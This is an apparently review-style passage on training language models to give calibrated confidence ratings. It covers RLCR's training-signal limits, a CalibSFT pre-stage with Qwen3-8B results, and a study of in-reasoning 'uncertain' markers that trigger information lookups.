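RLCR can reward only the ratings that a model produces during training, which Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found to be a serious limit in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They had Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B each answer a set of math problems ten times. All three gave most answers, including wrong ones, one of a few high ratings, and rated fewer than 5% of answers below 50%.

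Suppose a model can give rating $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, that this rating earns an average reward of $u_i$, and that the average over all ratings is *J*. The probabilities depend on adjustable scores $\eta_i$ inside the model. The training signal for each score is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

The training signal towards a rating is proportional to how often the model already gives that rating. For example, suppose a model can rate an answer either 95% or 30%, and the answer has a 30% chance of being right. The signal towards 30% is about 0.004 if the model gives that rating once in a hundred tries, and about 0.106, or 25 times as strong, if it gives each rating half the time. A model that almost never gives a low rating therefore learns very slowly to give one, even when low ratings would get a much higher reward.

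To fix this, the researchers added a stage of supervised fine-tuning, called CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. They had the model answer each problem 50 times and gave each response a new rating. This was the average of the share of the 50 responses that were right and a score for that response, 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 60% of the responses were right, a right one got 80% and a wrong one got 30%. These targets still average 60% for the problem, but training on them also teaches the model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

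Most problems were either very easy or very hard for the model, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers balanced the training examples so that each target appeared equally often. They trained the model's ratings on all the responses but its reasoning only on the correct ones, so that it wouldn't copy mistakes.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over sets of math problems and sets of general questions. This version had already been through post-training, unlike the base model in the RLCR experiment.

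| Training | Math: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | General questions: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 59.3%, 0.344, 0.719 | 45.4%, 0.469, 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64.2%, 0.315, 0.732 | 43.9%, 0.515, 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5%, 0.142, 0.799 | 46.4%, 0.255, 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 65.3%, 0.145, 0.824 | 44.0%, 0.312, 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2%, 0.086, 0.863 | 45.7%, 0.182, 0.713 |

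CalibSFT also improved average ECE and AUROC for the four other reinforcement learning methods tested. Used alone, it lowered ECE on general questions but made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning seems to have added that ability outside math.

Wang and colleagues report that AUROC did not rise during RLCR training without CalibSFT. On the test questions, however, the model's AUROC rose from 0.719 before training to 0.824 after. High initial ratings therefore slowed RLCR and kept the ratings from adjusting fully to difficulty, but did not stop it from improving the ranking. From an easier to a harder set of math problems, RLCR's accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its average rating fell by only 9.7%.

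This experiment suggests that rewarding only correct answers plays a smaller role than Damani and colleagues' experiment suggested. On math, that reward slightly improved both ECE and AUROC, and Qwen3-8B's ratings were already high before the researchers applied it. The model had already been through several kinds of post-training, so the experiment can't show where its high ratings came from.

### Expressing doubt before the answer

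A confidence rating at the end of a response comes too late to change the reasoning behind the answer. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared two places where a model could express doubt. One version gave a confidence score after its answer. The other wrote an "uncertain" marker while reasoning, so that another system could look up information before the model settled on an answer.

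A right answer with score *c* earned 2*c* − *c*², and a wrong one earned −*c*². This is equivalent to the RLCR reward, because 2*c* − *c*² equals 1 − (1 − *c*)². On factual questions, training with this reward reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors with ratings above 70%, which the paper counts as strongly overconfident, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

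Guo and colleagues also examined the model's internal state just before it wrote the score. Before training, this state pointed to a high score whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, it more often pointed to a low score when the answer was wrong. The model's internal representations otherwise changed little, which suggests that the model already had some information about its errors and learned to use it in its ratings.

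The marker had a simpler reward. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned 0 points with the marker and lost 2 without it. If the answer is right with probability *p*, using the marker pays when

$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 57\%$$

So the marker works like the penalties for wrong answers described in the theory section, except that the model still has to answer. The model received a further penalty if it used the marker more than twice.

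Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% before training to 59% afterwards. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of this gain may come from formatting. Before training, only 59% of the model's responses ended with an answer in the required form, compared with nearly 100% afterwards.

In a test of when to look up information, the researchers added a small classifier that used the model's internal state around the first marker to determine whether a lookup was needed. Before training, this system caught 128 of 848 wrong answers. After training, it caught 576 of 653, and about five in six of the lookups it triggered were for wrong answers. The markers appeared throughout the reasoning, so many of these lookups could happen while the answer could still change.
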